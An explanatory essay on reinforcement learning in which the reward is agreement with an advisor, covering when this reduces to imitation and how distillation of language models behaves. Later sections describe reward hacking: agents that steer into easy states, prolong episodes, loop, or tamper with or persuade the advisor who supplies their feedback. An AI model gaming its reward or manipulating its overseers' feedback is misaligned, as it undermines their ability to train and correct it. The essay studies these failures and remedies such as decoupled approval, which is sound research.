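# When agreement with an advisor is the reward: does reinforcement learning become imitation?

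## Three ways to reward an agent: outcomes, scores and agreement

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and comes to favour the actions that brought high rewards. Imitation learning is another branch, in which a system learns from examples to copy someone else's behaviour. Some training methods combine elements of both. The agent still tries actions and receives rewards, but each reward depends only on how closely its action matches the one an advisor (a person or another AI system) would have recommended, regardless of how the task turns out.

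Developers already train language models this way, mostly to transfer a large model's skills to a smaller, cheaper one. The method is also relevant to the AI safety problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. A less capable supervisor can recommend an action, but perhaps not the best one, and an agent that only copied the recommendation would waste any extra ability it had. So it matters whether an agent rewarded for agreement can learn to do more than copy.

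### States, actions, policies and returns

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, uses a hole of golf to explain much of the vocabulary. The *state* is the situation the agent faces, here the position of the ball. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as hitting the ball with a driver or a putter. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. For example, "always use the putter" is a policy. Each stroke brings a reward of −1 until the ball is in the hole.

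The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment to the end of the episode, an episode being one complete run of the task. In the textbook's example the putter-only policy takes six strokes from the tee, for a return of −6. Two drives and a putt take three, for a return of −3. Often a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

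When γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps ahead adds 8.1 to the return. Sutton and Barto call an agent "myopic" when γ is 0, because only the next reward counts.

The discussion below also relies on the *value of an action under a policy*, written $q_\pi(s,a)$, which is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy π from then on. For example, the value of the driver at the tee under the putter-only policy is the expected return from one drive followed only by putts. The policy would never pick the driver, but we can use this value to check whether a single departure from the policy would increase the expected return.

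### Trial and error, and copying

Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, compare reinforcement learning to walking around with a mobile phone in search of a signal. The signal bar measures how good the current spot is but doesn't show where the best spot is, so the walker has to explore, and then remembers the good places for next time. Policy-gradient methods, the kind developers mostly use on language models, work similarly. The agent samples an action from its current policy, and the training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make that action more likely, in proportion to the reward it earned.

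The simplest form of imitation learning is *behaviour cloning*. In Barto and Dietterich's example, a human teacher drives a car down a highway while a computer records pairs of car positions and steering actions. The learner then fits a policy to these pairs by maximising $\log \pi(a^* \mid s)$, the log probability of the recorded action $a^*$ in each recorded state $s$. This involves no trial and error and no reward. A well-known weakness is that the record leaves out states that a good driver never gets into. In work on language models, the same procedure is called supervised fine-tuning.

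### The three rewards

An *outcome reward* depends on what happens after the agent acts, such as whether it wins a game or writes a program that passes its tests. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) describes the usual version for AI agents that answer questions by searching for documents. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches any entry in a list of correct answers, ignoring differences in capitalization and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. This is called "exact match", but it differs from a reward for agreeing with an advisor because only the final answer has to match, and the agent can use any searches to reach it. The two kinds of reward are the same only when the whole task is a single action and the advisor wrote the answer key.

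An *action score* is an advisor's rating of the action the agent chose, and doesn't include what the advisor would have done instead. Advisors can sometimes rate an action even when they couldn't recommend one. Barto and Dietterich point out that few or no people can perform well at some tasks, such as master-level chess, but people can judge an attempt. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, define such scores precisely and call them approval. If the advisor prefers action $a_1$ to action $a_2$ in state *s*, then $a_1$ gets the higher score, and only the order matters. The score is supposed to account for an action's long-term consequences already, so the agent can optimise it with a discount factor of zero. This demands a lot of the advisor. The paper's theory assumes an advisor who knows the environment well enough to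 score accurately, and its experiments use a synthetic signal built to satisfy that assumption.

The advisor can also be a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) gives an evaluator model a question such as "Is the answer correct?" and uses the logarithm of the probability it assigns to "YES" as the reward.

An *agreement reward* depends only on how closely the agent's action matches the recommended one. In its exact-match form it is

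$$r(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the advisor's recommendation varies from one occasion to the next, an action's average reward is the probability that the advisor recommends it. *ActionOPD* (Yuan, Yi and colleagues, 2026) starts from this definition to train small language models to use software tools. At each state, a larger model supplies three sample actions. The small model's action earns 1 for matching one of them, plus a smaller bonus for each further match, and an invalid action earns −1. Actions match if they have the same meaning. Two calls to a weather tool with the same city and unit match whatever the order of the arguments, and another language model judges whether two messages to a customer convey the same thing. Training raised the small models' average score over four benchmarks by 3.3 to 6.9 percentage points. The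 best of them reached 40.0 while its advisor scored 71.2, so the small models were still far from good copies.

The graded-similarity form gives partial credit for near misses. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) split an expert's worked solution into steps and ask the agent for the next step at each point. The reward is $2M/T$, where *T* is the combined length of the expert's step and the agent's step, and *M* is the length of the passages they share. If the expert's step has 12 elements, the agent's has 8, and they share 6, the reward is 12/20, or 0.6. The agent can reason in any way before giving its step, because the comparison excludes that reasoning.

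*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) concludes that a reward giving partial credit for matching a teacher can rise without better answers. The paper describes a model trained to write instructions for another AI agent and rewarded for matching a teacher's instructions field by field. The reward rose from 0.57 to 0.74, but the model had learned to choose the same method, extraction from tables, for almost every question, since that choice already earned 0.67 of the credit available for that field. The grading is partly to blame, since a model that had reproduced the teacher's choices would have scored higher still.

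The log-probability form needs an advisor that can supply probabilities, such as a language model. The reward is $\log \pi_{\text{adv}}(a \mid s)$, the logarithm of the probability that the advisor would have taken the agent's action. Suppose the advisor would choose three actions with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. On average, an exact-match reward gives them 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, while the log-probability form gives about −0.22, −1.90 and −3.00. An action the advisor would never take gets a reward of minus infinity, so the form makes little sense for an advisor that always gives one fixed answer. It also leads to a different kind of copying from behaviour cloning. Both can be described by the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and depends on which comes first. According to *Distill Where You Fail* (2026), supervised fine-tuning minimises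 the divergence with the teacher first. On-policy distillation, which trains the agent on text it has produced, puts the agent first, and its reward combines the advisor's log-probability with a term for the agent's own log-probability.

Sutton and Barto write that a reward should convey what the agent is to achieve, not how. They warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might do so and lose the game. They would therefore advise against agreement rewards in general, since these convey only how the agent should act. People use them anyway because outcomes can be expensive or uninformative. In the work on instructions just mentioned, one run of the other agent took about four minutes and cost about a dollar, whereas comparing two sets of instructions requires no run at all. Deng and colleagues targeted problems so hard that a small model almost never reaches the right answer,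 so an outcome reward is zero on nearly every attempt. On 1,000 difficult mathematics questions, behaviour cloning left their model worse than before, an outcome reward helped a little, and the similarity reward helped much more. The best result came from the similarity reward followed by the outcome reward.

### Turning instruction into evaluation

Sutton and Barto distinguish two kinds of feedback. *Evaluative* feedback measures how good the chosen action was, and depends entirely on that action. *Instructive* feedback gives the correct action, and is the same whatever the agent did. Outcome rewards and action scores are evaluative. A recommendation is instructive, and behaviour cloning treats it as the correct action.

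An exact-match reward turns the advisor's recommendation into an evaluation of the agent's action. If the advisor recommends the first of three actions and the agent picks the third, the agent receives a 0. This rules out the third action but leaves two candidates, even though whoever computed the reward already knew the advisor's choice. *Multiclass learnability and the ERM principle* (2013) makes the same observation about guessing labels, where a correct guess reveals the label but a wrong one eliminates only the label guessed. With 100 possible actions and no prior knowledge, an agent needs about 50 guesses on average to find a recommendation that it could have been shown directly.

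*The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (Daniely and Halbertal, 2013) compares a learner that sees the right label after every guess with one that learns only whether its guess was right. With *k* labels, the second learner's error rate is at most about $8k\log k$ times the first's, provided that some rule available to the learner fits all the labels. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) tightens the worst-case factor to one proportional to *k* for learners that may randomise. With three actions, the increase in errors is modest. For a language model whose action is a paragraph of text, *k* is enormous and a word-for-word match would practically never happen. Matching by meaning and giving partial credit both ease the problem by making rewarded guesses more common.

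Barto and Dietterich observed that any task of learning from correct examples can become a reinforcement learning task if smaller errors earn larger rewards. They saw no clear reason to make this change, because it makes the task harder.

The relation between behaviour cloning and the exact-match reward is in fact very close. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the cloning update as a reinforcement learning update:

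$$\nabla \log \pi(a^* \mid s) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[a = a^*]}{\pi(a \mid s)}\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

The left side is the behaviour cloning update, which raises the log-probability of the recommended action. On the right, the agent samples its own action, and $\mathbf{1}[a=a^*]$ is the exact-match reward. The average weights each action by its probability, dividing by $\pi(a \mid s)$ cancels that weight, and the reward removes every action except $a^*$. Without this division, the right side is ordinary reinforcement learning on an exact-match reward. In any one state, the two methods' updates therefore point in the same direction on average but differ in size. If the agent gives the recommended action a probability of 0.01, the exact-match update is on average a hundredth the size of the cloning update. It also comes in rare, large steps, because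 99 in 100 sampled actions miss.

Wu and colleagues argue that dividing by the model's own probability does harm, because it produces very large updates on the examples the model finds least probable, and the model overfits to them. They multiply the cloning update by that probability, which cancels the division. Applied to a whole response, this gives the average exact-match update, calculated from the known answer without any guessing, though in practice they apply it token by token. On five mathematics benchmarks, it raised the average score of one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, by 15.66 points, compared with 2.09 for ordinary fine-tuning. The weighting that comes with an exact-match reward may therefore be worth keeping, even though the guessing is wasteful.

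### A two-step example

A small task is enough to compare all of these methods. The agent first chooses left, middle or right, then chooses x or y, and the episode ends with a payoff.

| First action | Payoff after x | Payoff after y |
|---|---|---|
| left | 5 | 6 |
| middle | 7 | 4 |
| right | 2 | 10 |

The four states are the start and the three positions the first action can lead to. The advisor recommends left at the start and x in all three later positions, including the two that cannot be reached by going left. Following the advisor throughout gives a payoff of 5. The highest possible payoff is 10, from choosing right and then y.

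An outcome reward would be the payoff itself. An agreement reward ignores the payoffs and depends on whether the agent's choices match the advisor's, "left" and "x". Can an agent rewarded only for agreement learn to do anything the advisor does not already do?

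## The argument that the agent becomes a copy of its advisor

There is a short argument that it cannot. It needs seven premises:

1. The reward depends only on whether the agent's action matches the recommended one.
2. The advisor has one fixed recommendation for each state.
3. The advisor does not change during training.
4. The agent observes everything that the recommendation depends on.
5. The agent can represent the advisor's policy, meaning that some setting of its parameters produces that policy.
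6. Every episode has the same number of steps, or else optimisation is myopic (a discount factor of 0).
7. Training reaches the highest possible expected return.

Suppose that every episode has *T* steps and every match earns 1. The expected return is then

$$\mathbb{E}[G] = T - \mathbb{E}[\text{number of steps at which the agent departs from the recommendation}]$$

The advisor's own policy never departs from the recommendations, so it earns *T*, the maximum. A policy with any chance of departing earns less, and it can't make up the loss elsewhere because no step gives a reward above 1. Every optimal policy therefore takes the recommended action in every state it reaches. Since it also starts where the advisor would, it visits the same states with the same probabilities, and its expected performance on the task equals the advisor's. The conclusion still holds with discounting, which only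 changes the size of each loss.

The argument is simpler still for a myopic planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give such a planner a reward of 1 for whatever action a certain policy would take and 0 for any other, and the planner reproduces the policy. They wanted to warn people who infer human preferences from behaviour, since any behaviour is consistent with wanting only to behave that way. The lemma also explains why an agent learns so little about the task from an agreement reward, because the reward contains no information beyond the advisor's policy.

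*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a version of the argument that works for episodes of any length. The reward is 0 for any action a given policy would take and −1 for any other, so the return can never exceed 0. If the given policy never randomises, it is the only optimum. If it does, any other policy that takes only the same actions is equally good, so this reward can't uniquely identify an advisor that randomises its recommendations.

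In the two-step example, the advisor recommends left and then x. Each possible route earns the following:

| Agent's choices | Agreement return | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| left, x | 2 | 5 |
| left, y | 1 | 6 |
| middle, x | 1 | 7 |
| middle, y | 0 | 4 |
| right, x | 1 | 2 |
| right, y | 0 | 10 |

The advisor's route has the highest agreement return and a payoff of 5. The route with the highest payoff earns no agreement reward.

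### Why exploration does not help

Because reinforcement learning agents explore, the agent may well try right and then y at some point. But the payoff of 10 isn't part of its reward, so it receives zero for each action and has no reason to repeat them.

Suppose that partway through training the agent chooses left, middle and right with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, which it computes from a numerical score for each action. If training credits the first choice only with its own reward, the average policy-gradient update changes the scores for left, middle and right in proportion to +0.16, −0.04 and −0.12. Training moves the agent away from right, which is its most likely choice and leads to the payoff of 10. The update would be the same if that payoff were a million. Exploration is still useful under an agreement reward, but only for finding out what the advisor recommends.

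### The same maximum, reached differently

Someone who calls this kind of training "just imitation" could mean that the advisor's policy earns the highest agreement reward, that the training process is the same as in imitation learning, or that the agent can't perform better than its advisor. The proof establishes the first claim without needing the premise that training reaches that policy. It doesn't settle the second. The third follows only when all seven premises hold.

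Papers on language models sometimes treat the first two claims as one. *GFT* (2026) uses the term "formal equivalence" for the identity between the cloning update and a reweighted exact-match update, though ordinary reinforcement learning lacks the reweighting. Wu and colleagues describe the same identity as only a theoretical lens. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) adds that rewriting the update doesn't change which states the agent trains in. Behaviour cloning uses the states in the advisor's record, which in the two-step example are the start and the position after left. An agent exploring under an agreement reward also visits the other two positions and learns to choose x there.

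The two objectives differ as well. Let *p* be the probability that the agent gives the one correct answer to a question. An exact-match reward maximises *p*, while cloning maximises $\log p$. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relates them with the expansion

$$\log p = -(1-p) - \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} - \frac{(1-p)^3}{3} - \dots$$

The first term is the exact-match objective plus a constant. When *p* is 0.9, the first term is −0.10 and the full sum is about −0.105, so the objectives nearly coincide. When *p* is 0.01, the values are −0.99 and about −4.6, so cloning puts far more weight on improving that answer than exact match does. Both objectives are highest when *p* is 1.

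The paper also describes a family of methods between the two. The agent makes *N* attempts at each question, and the algorithm averages its update over the successful attempts instead of all *N*. On average this gives the gradient of the first *N* terms, so extra attempts bring the training closer to cloning's objective. This approach made repeated attempts at test time up to 20 times more efficient than GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, did. Wu and colleagues, however, got better results by removing the extra weight on improbable answers. The results probably differ because their weight fell on individual tokens (words or parts of words) in somebody else's text, while here it falls on whole questions that the model seldom gets right, and the model learns from solutions it wrote itself.

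In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters when the optimum is the same. They trained teacher models to end a list one item early in about a fifth of their outputs, a mistake the student models almost never made. They then distilled the teachers into the students with two methods, both of which used text the students wrote and had the teacher's policy as their optimum. One method showed the student which token the teacher would choose at each point. The other only graded the student's own token, by how much more probable it was under the teacher than under the student. After 42 training steps, showing the teacher's choice had raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, and grading had raised it by less than 0.05 points.

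The cause was the size of the update. Under grading, the push towards a token is proportional to the probability that the student already gives it. For a student that makes the mistake 7 times in 10,000 and a teacher that makes it 1 time in 5, the calculated push starts at about 0.008 under grading and 0.4 when the student is shown the teacher's choice. When the researchers enlarged the graded update at that one decision to match the other method's, the mistake did transfer. It also transferred in 3 of 8 longer runs with one model family, and quickly to students that already made it about once in a thousand outputs. Grading was therefore still making the student a copy of the teacher, but slowly, and stopping early would have left a student without the teacher's flaw.

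### Why the performance limit needs every premise

Stopping early can have the same effect in the two-step example. An agent that has learned to go left but still chooses x and y equally often gets an average payoff of 5.5. More training raises its agreement return from 1.5 to 2 and lowers its payoff to 5. An agent that can only choose y at the second step can't represent the advisor's policy, but it can still earn a match by going left, and it gets 6. Both agents beat the advisor by luck. An agent that had learned to choose x but still went right would get 2.

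A nearly perfect copy may also perform quite differently from the original. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, quote a standard bound on how far a student's performance can fall below its teacher's:

$$J(\pi_T) - J(\pi_S) \le \frac{2\sqrt{2}\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon}$$

Here *J* is the expected return on the actual task, $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value a reward can have, and ε is an upper limit on the KL divergence between teacher and student, averaged over the states the teacher visits. If ε is 0, there is no shortfall. But with rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and an ε of 0.01, the bound is about 28, while the returns of any two policies can differ by at most 20. The bound therefore guarantees nothing until ε is smaller. It also limits only how much worse the student can be than the teacher, not how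 much better.

### Ceilings claimed and ceilings measured

Researchers have published claims of a ceiling without stating these premises. In a review of earlier work, Deng and colleagues write that distillation "imposes a performance ceiling on the student". They cite *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024), whose introduction describes distilled models as "naturally bounded by the capabilities of their teacher model". The introduction lists this limit among several worries about relying on distillation, without proof.

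The experiments in that paper don't settle the matter either. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on solutions from OpenAI's o1-mini. Their model solved 13 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, while another OpenAI model, o1-preview, solved 12. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) points out that this doesn't mean the student overtook its teacher, because o1-mini also beats o1-preview. o1-mini solved 21. The student's much lower score is compatible with a ceiling, but incomplete copying could equally explain it. Both remarks concern supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions, so they apply to agreement rewards only by analogy.

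Deng and colleagues' comparison of cloning with a similarity reward is better evidence that the process matters. Cloning lowered their model's average from 24.6 to 16.3, while the similarity reward raised it from 24.6 to 27.6. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the rewarded model could also reason in its own way before each step, but the two methods clearly produced different results from the same target.

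Students do sometimes outperform their teachers. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) reports one that equalled its teacher on two years of AIME problems and scored 100% on AMC23, another set of competition problems, where the teacher scored 95%. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so the student solved just two more than its teacher. This is too small a difference to show that distillation reliably produces students better than their teachers, but it does show that the ceiling doesn't hold for every trained model. The result doesn't contradict the proof, because language models normally sample their answers, so the teacher had no single recommendation per state, and the problems tested the student's ability to generalise as well as to copy.

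The student's own starting ability may matter more than the teacher's. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) compared small models before and after on-policy distillation. Their success rate on a single attempt rose, but on every benchmark it stayed below the share of problems the same model could solve before training when given many attempts. The gains came from problems the model had previously solved only some of the time. Smaller students stayed further below the teacher. This fits what Li and colleagues found about mistakes. If grading mostly strengthens what a student already does occasionally, then a good step that the student almost never takes should transfer as slowly as an equally rare bad one.

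### A ceiling on decisions is not a ceiling on usefulness

Even when all seven premises hold, the limit applies only to the quality of decisions. A perfect copy of a human expert could answer in a second instead of an hour, for a fraction of the price, give the same answer late at night as in the morning, and run in thousands of places at once. The proof assumes that an action has the same effect no matter who takes it or how long they take to choose it. This is false on a timed task, where a faster copy could score higher than the advisor while making the same decisions.

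A copy may also work where its advisor can't. Messikommer and colleagues trained a drone to avoid obstacles using only camera images. Its teacher relied on exact information about the drone's surroundings, which is available in a simulator but usually not in real flight.

Copying several advisors can also be useful. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, used reinforcement learning to turn copies of one language model into specialists in fields such as mathematics and programming, then distilled the specialists back into the original. In ordinary on-policy distillation the optimum is the teacher's policy, so the merged model can at best equal each specialist in its own field, though it would still be more useful overall than any of them. The merged model consistently outperformed all the specialists only when training gave extra weight to how each specialist differed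 from the original model. With that change, the reward no longer depends only on matching the teacher, and the optimal policy goes beyond the teacher's.

But extra copies don't improve any single decision. In the two-step example, a thousand copies of the advisor would collect 5,000 between them, and none would ever find the 10.

### What can happen without each premise

| Premise | Without it |
|---|---|
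| Only matching earns reward | A reward for outcomes can give the agent a reason to ignore advice when another action pays more. |
| One recommendation per state | An agent that always takes an inconsistent advisor's most frequent recommendation may avoid the advisor's occasional mistakes. |
| The advisor doesn't change | The agent has a moving target, and can keep improving if the advisor does. |
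| The agent observes everything the recommendation depends on | The agent can't tell when to follow which recommendation, like a student in Messikommer and colleagues' maze that couldn't tell a safe path from lava. |
| The agent can represent the advisor's policy | The agent settles for the closest match available to it, which will usually perform worse. |
| Episodes have a fixed length, or optimisation is myopic | An agent that earns a reward for every match may prolong the episode to collect more of them. |
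| Training reaches the maximum | The agent ends up somewhere between its starting policy and the advisor's, lacking some of the advisor's skills and perhaps some of its mistakes. |

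## Agents that plan for future agreement

The proof that agreement training produces a copy of the advisor assumed that the agent can always match the recommendation, and that either all episodes have the same length or optimisation is myopic. Without those conditions, an agent that maximises its total agreement over an episode may depart from the advice on purpose, because missing one match now can lead to more matches later.

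### Seeking states where the advice is easy to match

Suppose the advisor is so inconsistent that even the agent's best guess matches the recommendation only 60% of the time. An agent that always makes its best guess earns 6 on average over ten steps. But another action, which the advisor never recommends, leads to states where the advisor always recommends the same thing. An agent that starts with this action earns 0 for it and then 1 for each of the nine remaining steps, for a return of 9.

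A chess program rewarded for matching a grandmaster's moves might steer towards positions where it has only one legal move, because it can't fail to match there. It would earn a high return but lose the game. This can happen even if the advisor is consistent, because an agent also fails to match when the advisor knows something the agent doesn't, or when the agent can't represent the advisor's policy.

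Let *p* be the probability of a match in ordinary states, and suppose the agent always matches in the easy ones. With *n* steps left, best guesses earn *np* on average and the detour earns *n* − 1, so the detour is better when *n* is greater than 1/(1 − *p*). At 60% agreement, three remaining steps are enough. At 99%, more than 100 are needed. Discounting also weakens the incentive. In the ten-step example, the detour is better only if the discount factor is above roughly 0.6. A myopic agent gives its best guess because it counts only the current step, where the guess earns 0.6 on average and the detour earns 0.

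### Prolonging the episode

When episodes vary in length, an agent can gain by departing from the advice even if it could match every recommendation. Suppose the advisor would finish a task in five steps, so an agent that copies it earns 5. Another agent matches the first four recommendations but then, instead of finishing, prolongs the episode to step 20. If it matches every later recommendation, its return is 4 + 0 + 15, or 19. A customer-service agent could do this by asking one more question when its advisor would have closed the case. A myopic agent would finish at the fifth step, because finishing earns 1 at that step and anything else earns 0.

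Researchers described a similar problem in the late 1990s in work on reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide an agent's learning. Agents sometimes went in loops to collect these rewards. The problem also affects adversarial imitation learning, in which a second model, called a discriminator, learns to tell an expert's behaviour from the agent's. The agent earns a reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that one common form of this reward is always positive, while the agent gets nothing once the episode is over. The agent can therefore collect more reward by looping near the expert's path than by finishing the task.

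Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with three states. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal, but an agent can also go back from the second state to the first. If each match with the expert earns 1 and each miss earns 0, the expert's route earns 2. An agent that goes back once earns 3, from a match, a miss and two more matches, and each further loop adds another 1. With discounting, looping is better whenever $\gamma + \gamma^2 > 1$, or when $\gamma$ is above about 0.62. Kostrikov and colleagues also calculated the result for the discriminator's reward with a discount factor of 0.99. The expert's route would earn more than looping only if the first step's reward were less than about 2% of the last step's, and the actual figure was about 63%.

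This "survival bias" helps when the task is to survive. Kostrikov and colleagues tested a simulated one-legged robot that must hop without falling over, using an untrained discriminator that gave every action the same positive reward. The agent saw no demonstrations, yet it reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behaviour cloning. On robot-arm tasks that called for finishing quickly, an always-positive reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

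One remedy is to give a reward of 0 for a match and −1 for a miss. An agent that can match every recommendation then has no reason to prolong the episode, because no return can exceed 0. But an agent that misses 40% of the time averages −0.4 per step, so it can increase its return by ending the episode early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this "termination bias". Kostrikov and colleagues instead learned a reward for having finished, based on whether the expert's episodes end that way. According to the 2020 paper, this can hinder learning when an episode can end in several ways and only some complete the task.

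### Rewards from people

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone found the same problem in agents that learn from human approval. In their TAMER framework, a person watches the agent and presses one key to reward it or another to punish it. The program learns to predict the person's reward for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up future rewards, so its discount factor is zero. The key presses are action scores, but a trainer who rewards the actions they would have taken themselves is in effect rewarding agreement.

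In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone took reward models learned from 19 people who had trained a simulated car to rock its way up a hill. They trained new agents on these models with various discount factors. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with 0.99, 18 did. The agents collected more predicted reward as they got worse at the task. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents trained without discounting, and all five went in circles.

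They attribute this to "positive circuits", loops whose rewards add up to more than zero. Such loops are common because people tend to reward more than they punish. In earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers did so, including eight whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game of Tetris.

The 19 people had trained myopic agents, and might have given different rewards to agents that planned ahead. So the researchers had 42 other people train agents to cross a small grid, each with one of five discount factors. Success fell as the discount factor rose. The drop from 0 to 0.9 was statistically significant, but the drop from 0 to 0.7 wasn't. Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained a positive circuit.

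In a follow-up, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) sent the agent back to the start whenever it reached the goal, so that finishing no longer cut off its future rewards. Agents then did about equally well with every discount factor below 1. Those with a factor of 0.99 had also learned something about the goal. When the researchers blocked the usual path, 9 of the 19 successfully trained agents found another way round. No agent with a factor below 0.9 did.

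Planning ahead could therefore let an agent outperform its trainer, but only if the rewards contain information about the goal. Knox and Stone note that a reward of +1 for following a desired policy and −1 for anything else contains information only about the policy. A high discount factor with an agreement reward therefore creates the incentive to circle without helping the agent outperform its trainer.

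### Longer answers from language models

Similar problems have appeared in language models. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained models on mathematics problems, using another model to score each step of a solution. When they credited each step with the sum of the scores that followed, the models learned to write high-scoring "thinking" steps without solving the problem, and training collapsed early. Using the lowest later score instead made training much more stable and matched the results of rewarding correct answers in 30% as many training steps.

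These were action scores, but the same change would work for agreement. The lowest exact-match reward in an episode is 1 only if every action matches, so neither a detour nor a longer episode could raise it. However, an agent that agrees with the advisor 60% of the time would earn a reward in only about 6 of every 1,000 ten-step episodes.

Myopic training still allows some kinds of unnecessary length. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a model to edit film trailers using software tools. One version learned only from the quality of the finished edit, and another also received a score from a judge model after each turn. The second version averaged 82 turns, compared with 45 for the first, and ran out of budget in 44.1% of its attempts, compared with 0.3%. Its judge scores kept rising while its results got worse.

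Planning for future scores can't be the direct cause, because the algorithm credited each turn only with its own judge score. Perhaps the judge scored another look at the footage higher than finishing, in which case even a myopic agent would keep looking. When Zhao and colleagues phased out the judge's scores partway through training, only 6.2% of attempts ran out of budget, and the overall result was the best of any method they tried. An exact-match reward wouldn't cause this problem if the advisor recommended finishing at the right time.

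On-policy distillation provides evidence about agreement itself as a reward, since the student is rewarded for writing text to which the teacher assigns high probability. Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, credited each token only with its own reward. Training went well at first, but then, over about 30 steps, nearly all responses grew to the length limit, many became repetitive, and accuracy fell sharply. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so the teacher also gave further repetition a high probability. After the collapse, the average advantage of repetitive tokens (which determines how strongly training reinforces them) was four to nine times that of other tokens.

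The students ended up in easy states without planning to. Training reinforced repetition where it already occurred, so the students repeated themselves more, and repetitive text made up more of the data for the next update. A discount factor of zero removes the incentive to enter a state for later rewards, but it doesn't stop this feedback loop. Luo and colleagues prevented the collapse by mixing in complete worked solutions and keeping the student close to a reference model, which raised average accuracy by 7.2%.

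Defining a match badly can have a similar effect. In *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found students and teachers that ended their answers with different special tokens. The student was penalized whenever it used its own end token, because the teacher gave that token a low probability even if it would also have stopped there. In one model family, the student's probability of using its end token fell from roughly 0.8 to almost zero. Treating the different end tokens as the same action largely solved the problem, though one model's answers still grew longer late in training.

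*When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) also describes students whose responses grew during training and eventually became longer than the teacher's.

### Influencing the advisor

An agent can also raise its agreement by changing what the advisor recommends. In the ten-step example, it could spend the first step persuading the advisor to recommend the same simple action from then on, and again earn 9 instead of 6. Uesato and colleagues give the related example of a personal assistant that learns to make its user's preferences easier to satisfy. They call it "tampering" when an agent interferes with the process that produces its feedback.

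Myopic optimisation removes the incentive to influence later recommendations, which is one reason why MONA, a more recent training method, uses it. But if an action affects the reward for that same action, even a myopic agent can gain from it. *Decoupled approval* is Uesato and colleagues' solution to this remaining problem. The advisor scores one action while the agent carries out another:

1. In state *s*, the agent samples an action *a* and, independently, a query *k* from the same policy.
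2. The agent carries out *a*.
3. The advisor scores *k*, and the agent receives this score, possibly altered by the effects of *a*.
4. The training algorithm changes the probability of *k* in proportion to the score received.

The guarantee assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score whatever the query was. If $\delta(s,k)$ is the true score and *c* is the amount added, the average update is

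$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

The last term splits this way because *a* and *k* are independent, and it equals zero because the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ under the policy is always zero. The average update is therefore the same as without tampering.

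For example, suppose an honest action has a true score of 1, and a tampering action has a true score of 0 but adds 10 to any score the agent receives. The agent chooses each action half the time. In ordinary training, the honest action gets 1 and the tampering action gets 10. With decoupling, tampering adds an average of 5 to both scores, so the honest action gets 6 and the tampering action gets 5.

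Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples and could physically disturb the objects that stored their feedback. The approval scores came from another agent that had trained with secure rewards. The table shows results for a task in which the agents also had to unlock a door. Q-learning is a method that estimates the value of each action instead of adjusting the policy directly.

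| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Myopic approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Myopic approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

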